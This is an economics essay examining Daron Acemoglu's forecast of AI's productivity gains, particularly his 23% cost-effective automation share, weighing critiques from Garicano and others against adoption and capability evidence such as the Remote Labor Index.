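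Even the 49% estimate is based on each firm employing its own engineers. The share would be higher for tasks that workers can do with a chatbot subscription, or with a product that one software company adapts for a whole industry. It would be lower where a mistake is serious enough that a person has to redo the work to check it. The estimate also depends on how vision tasks are spread across firms, and text tasks may be spread differently. For example, a company's sales, legal and personnel departments can all use the same writing assistant, while a detector for spoiled eggs is useful only to the people who handle eggs.

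## Have rising capabilities and actual use overtaken the estimate?

Most of Acemoglu's inputs come from models that are now several generations old. The writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and GPT-4 rated the tasks for exposure. Critics object that numbers from that period can't stay accurate for ten years. A 2018 list of jobs exposed to AI would probably have left out graphic design and creative writing, but a few years later both were near the top of such lists. The objection is a good one to the forecast, but it applies mostly to inputs other than the 23%.

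### Which inputs do better models change?

Rising capabilities would most obviously affect the exposed share. GPT-4's ratings go up in steps of 25 percentage points, and Acemoglu counts only tasks rated above 50%. A task rated 50% adds nothing to his 20% exposed share, but it would count if better models raised its rating by one step. The ratings already allow for some future progress, because they include software that developers might build on the models of the time. Acemoglu left out a broader version of the measure because he considered it too speculative for a ten-year forecast.

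Better models should also save more time on each task, which would raise the 27% labor saving. If they doubled both the exposed share and the labor saving but left the 23% unchanged, the ten-year TFP gain would quadruple to about 2.7%.

Better models have a less clear effect on the 23%, because it is a fraction of exposed work. Suppose they raised the exposed share from 20% to 30% of GDP, but none of the newly exposed work was worth automating. AI would still affect 4.6% of GDP, and the cost-effective share of exposed work would fall from 23% to about 15%. A critic who raises the exposed share and keeps the 23% assumes that the new tasks are as cheap to automate as the old ones. Better models would raise the 23% only if they made AI cheaper to deploy, mainly by removing the need for costly customization.

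### Garicano's version

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, objects to Acemoglu's method as well as his inputs. In his conference slides, *Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he lists Acemoglu's figures, including the 23%, and argues that nobody can estimate AI's impact without an input for the amount of computing power available or its "skill level". He would want to know how problem-solving ability varies across the population, how much machine time firms will deploy, and what share of problems AI can solve on its own. He doesn't supply these numbers, so he has no rival forecast in the slides.

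He also cites a claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that computing gets 100,000 times cheaper over ten years. Such a drop would greatly increase how much AI the world can run, but it would affect the 23% estimate much less, because computing is a small part of the cost of a custom vision system.

In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group, Garicano explains why he expects sudden jumps. As long as a person has to catch AI's mistakes, that person's time limits output, so an AI assistant makes a lawyer only somewhat faster. Once AI can work unsupervised, that limit disappears. His example is the customer-service assistant that made human agents 14% faster. If a later system could handle 60% of questions on its own, it would save about 60% of the labor, minus the labor needed to check that it had handled them properly.

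Anson Ho, interviewing Garicano, asked about Garicano's own model of how firms train junior staff, not Acemoglu's. Ho suggested that an estimate made three years earlier, with much worse AI models, might have come out quite differently, and that one made today might be irrelevant in three years. Garicano agreed, and said the same was true of all work on AI.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, comes closer to the kind of model Garicano wants, with the path of AI capabilities as an input. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US GDP growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. The range is so wide because the results depend on the assumed path. The model is useful for working out what a given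 path would mean, but it doesn't forecast which path AI will take.

In Mounk's 2026 podcast *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano calls AI probably as big a revolution as the industrial one, but expects slow steps such as clinical trials and planning permission to hold back growth. He also distinguishes between tasks and jobs. Radiologists spend only about 30% of their time looking at scans, so even a free and perfect scan reader would leave most of their work in place.

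He gives an example of how much time newer models save. He spent six months classifying and analyzing 46,000 speeches from the European Parliament for a study of climate debates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeated the analysis for debates about AI in six to ten hours. The time saved is far more than 27%, but the agent had all the files from the first study to copy, so the comparison overstates what it would save on a new project.

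### Acemoglu's defense

Acemoglu answers that productivity depends on more than capability. In his paper, he gives several reasons why the 0.66% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

Acemoglu also expects adoption to be slow. Under 1.5% of US businesses were investing in AI in 2019, and many of the tasks exposed to AI are done by small and medium-sized firms, which he doesn't expect to change quickly. Adoption by smaller firms could be slower still if a few companies came to monopolize AI tools.

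The 2019 figure predates ChatGPT by three years and is no longer a useful guide. The best recent official evidence comes from Federal Reserve staff, who did most of their analysis in June. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. So Acemoglu's number is out of date, but his broader point still holds for now.

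Another reason is that firms adopting a major technology have to reorganize how they work, which is expensive and slow. Productivity may therefore stay flat or fall for years before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Acemoglu cites a prediction by Greenwood and Yorukoglu that the flat part lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies. In that case, his average cost saving of 14.4% on affected tasks would be too high for the first ten years.

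Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that Elsie Peng, a Goldman Sachs economist, finds a shorter delay for computers. In her industry data, computing slightly reduced productivity for four years, produced statistically significant gains only after eight, and had its largest effect, about 0.6 percentage points, in year twelve. If the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to that of the personal computer in 1981, the gains from AI would start to show around 2030 and peak around 2034, just within Acemoglu's ten years.

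Computers are only one precedent, and AI could be slower. Goldman estimates that every dollar spent on computing hardware required at least another $1.70 for software, data and reorganization. Spending on AI hardware is already rising faster than spending on computers did at the same stage, but spending on reorganization seems to be rising more slowly than in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some of the reorganization spending.

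### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Acemoglu's remaining reason, and the only one he quantifies, is that the experiments behind his 27% mostly tested easy tasks, so he expects smaller gains from hard ones. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between an action and its result. Boiling an egg is easy by this definition, and so is writing a standard piece of code, which either runs or crashes. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because it has many possible causes and there is no large, reliable record of correct diagnoses to learn from.

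To estimate what share of exposed tasks are easy, he and an assistant classified the verbs in the task descriptions as easy (such as "count" and "transcribe") or hard (such as "diagnose" and "advise"), and did the same for broader categories of work activity. They then labeled a random 500 tasks by hand and trained a statistical model to predict the labels. The model gave a 98% probability that maintaining equipment service records is easy, and about 10% for interviewing credit card applicants. By this method, easy tasks made up 72.6% of exposed tasks, weighted by pay.

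For hard tasks, Acemoglu assumes a labor saving of 7%, about a quarter of the 27%. He gets this by halving the 14% from the customer-service experiment, since he thinks many hard tasks are more difficult than simple customer service.

| Exposed tasks that AI affects | Share of GDP | Labor saving | Total cost saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.3% | 27% | 14.4% | 0.48% |
| Hard | 1.3% | 7% | 3.7% | 0.05% |
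| All | 4.6% | | | 0.53% |

This reduces the forecast by about 20%, from 0.66% to 0.53%. The 7% saving on hard tasks is a guess, but it doesn't matter very much. The total would be 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard tasks and 0.66% if it saved as much as on easy ones. The split between easy and hard tasks is also uncertain. Acemoglu thinks the model classifies writing as easy too readily. For example, it assigns a 67% probability that writing reports and academic papers on climate studies is easy. So 73% is probably an upper limit on the easy share for the AI models of the time.

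Acemoglu's argument about hard tasks is partly that, without a clear measure of success, an AI system has to learn from what people do and will tend to end up about as good as the average person. But a system that only matches the average worker can still save a lot of money if it costs much less. In Svanberg et al.'s model, a system only has to match an acceptable worker.

Slow adoption reduces the share of GDP that AI affects by a given date, while reorganization costs and hard tasks reduce the saving. None of these is direct evidence about the share of exposed work worth automating, so Acemoglu could be right about all of them even if that share were 50% rather than 23%.

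### What Acemoglu has said since

Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed despite two years of rapid progress in AI. He gave Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, a figure of 0.55%, compared with the 0.53% above. In an October 2026 exchange that the economist Joshua Gans collected (Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*), he writes that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities", though he worries that the labs are building a distorted kind of intelligence.

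Acemoglu thinks these capabilities are a long way from finished products. In a July 2026 essay, translated into Chinese as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over ten years. As a cautionary example, he cites Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got little from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. The "less than 5%" is close to his old 4.6%, but the 4.6% also includes tasks on which AI only helps a person work faster.

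Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do more or less any mental work a person can). In an earlier interview, MoneyWeek's *No need to run from the robots*, he said he would probably have to rewrite his estimates if someone built it, but doubted that anyone would within five to ten years.

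This is a reasonable answer to people who expect AI to transform growth within a few years. But it is a weak defense of the 23%, because cheaper engineering and data, or products that many firms can share, could raise that figure without AGI.

### What the vision study's co-author says

In June 2026, Goldman Sachs recorded a podcast with separate interviews of Acemoglu, Joseph Briggs and Neil Thompson, a co-author of the vision study. Only Thompson raises cost-effectiveness directly. He says AI must first be capable of the task, then have access to the right information, such as a patient's private medical records, and then be worth the cost. He says his lab has found that in many cases it might not be, because the task may need "such an exacting system that it would cost a lot to run".

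Thompson expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and a long tail of tasks to be automated much later or never. He compares this with the 1980s, when people identified many routine tasks that computers could do, and says firms have automated only a fraction of them. He gives no new percentage, though, and says he has no easy answer on how fast adoption will go. His argument supports including a cost filter in the forecast, but not any particular value for it.

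Acemoglu makes a different argument about cost. He says that large employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications, and that leaving workers and managers to write their own prompts is slow and inconsistent. He makes an exception for coding, where the models are good and the users are expert enough to check the output. AI agents could help, but he doubts that "every company" is likely to develop its own applications, or that doing so would be productive. He would prefer developers to sell tools, like a Microsoft Office for AI, that other companies can simply adopt.

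His statement matters because the 23% estimate is based on each firm paying for its own system, and such tools would remove that need. He and his critics therefore seem to agree on what would raise the share but disagree about how soon it will happen.

Briggs doesn't discuss cost-effectiveness. He expects productivity to rise 15% once firms have fully adopted AI, and about 9% of US workers to have to change jobs over ten years.

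### What recent evidence can show

The clearest evidence of rising capability is the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

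The score measures capability, not savings, but it can be used to estimate roughly when the agent would save money. Suppose a firm gives every project to the AI, has someone check the results, and pays a freelancer to redo the failures. If all projects cost the same, a success rate of 2.5% saves money only if the AI and the checking together cost less than 2.5% of the freelancer's fee, which is very unlikely. At a success rate of 41.3%, that limit rises to 41.3% of the fee. A large rise in reliability can therefore turn a clear loss into a plausible saving, even if the AI gets no cheaper.

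This is a reason to think the cost-effective share has risen for this kind of work, but it's hard to say how far that applies to ordinary jobs. A freelance project usually comes with a brief and the necessary files, so it avoids Thompson's information hurdle, which a firm's own work often faces.

Anthropic has also estimated productivity gains from how people use Claude. This approach treats use as evidence that AI is worth using, because people presumably wouldn't keep bringing it tasks if it didn't help. That would be a useful alternative to extrapolating from vision systems, but the tasks aren't representative, because people bring Claude the work they expect it to do well. The time savings also rely on Claude's own estimates of how long a person would have taken. The results may be fairly informative about tasks that people already do with AI, but we can't use them to determine what fraction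 of all exposed work is worth doing with AI.

Evidence of low use is just as hard to interpret. Firms may not use AI because it doesn't pay, because they haven't got round to trying it, or because their workers avoid the tools they have already bought. Only the first explanation would support a low cost-effective share. On the third, Lichtenberg cites a survey by WalkMe, a software company, in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand.

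National productivity figures are the least direct evidence on the 23% estimate. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. That is consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with one twice as large. His baseline adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and raising the cost-effective share from 23% to 50% would make that about 0.14. A difference that small would be very hard to detect in national statistics after a few years, even if the gains arrived evenly. The figures are somewhat stronger evidence against Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year, but if AI follows Peng's timetable for computers, most of the gain wouldn't be visible before 2030.
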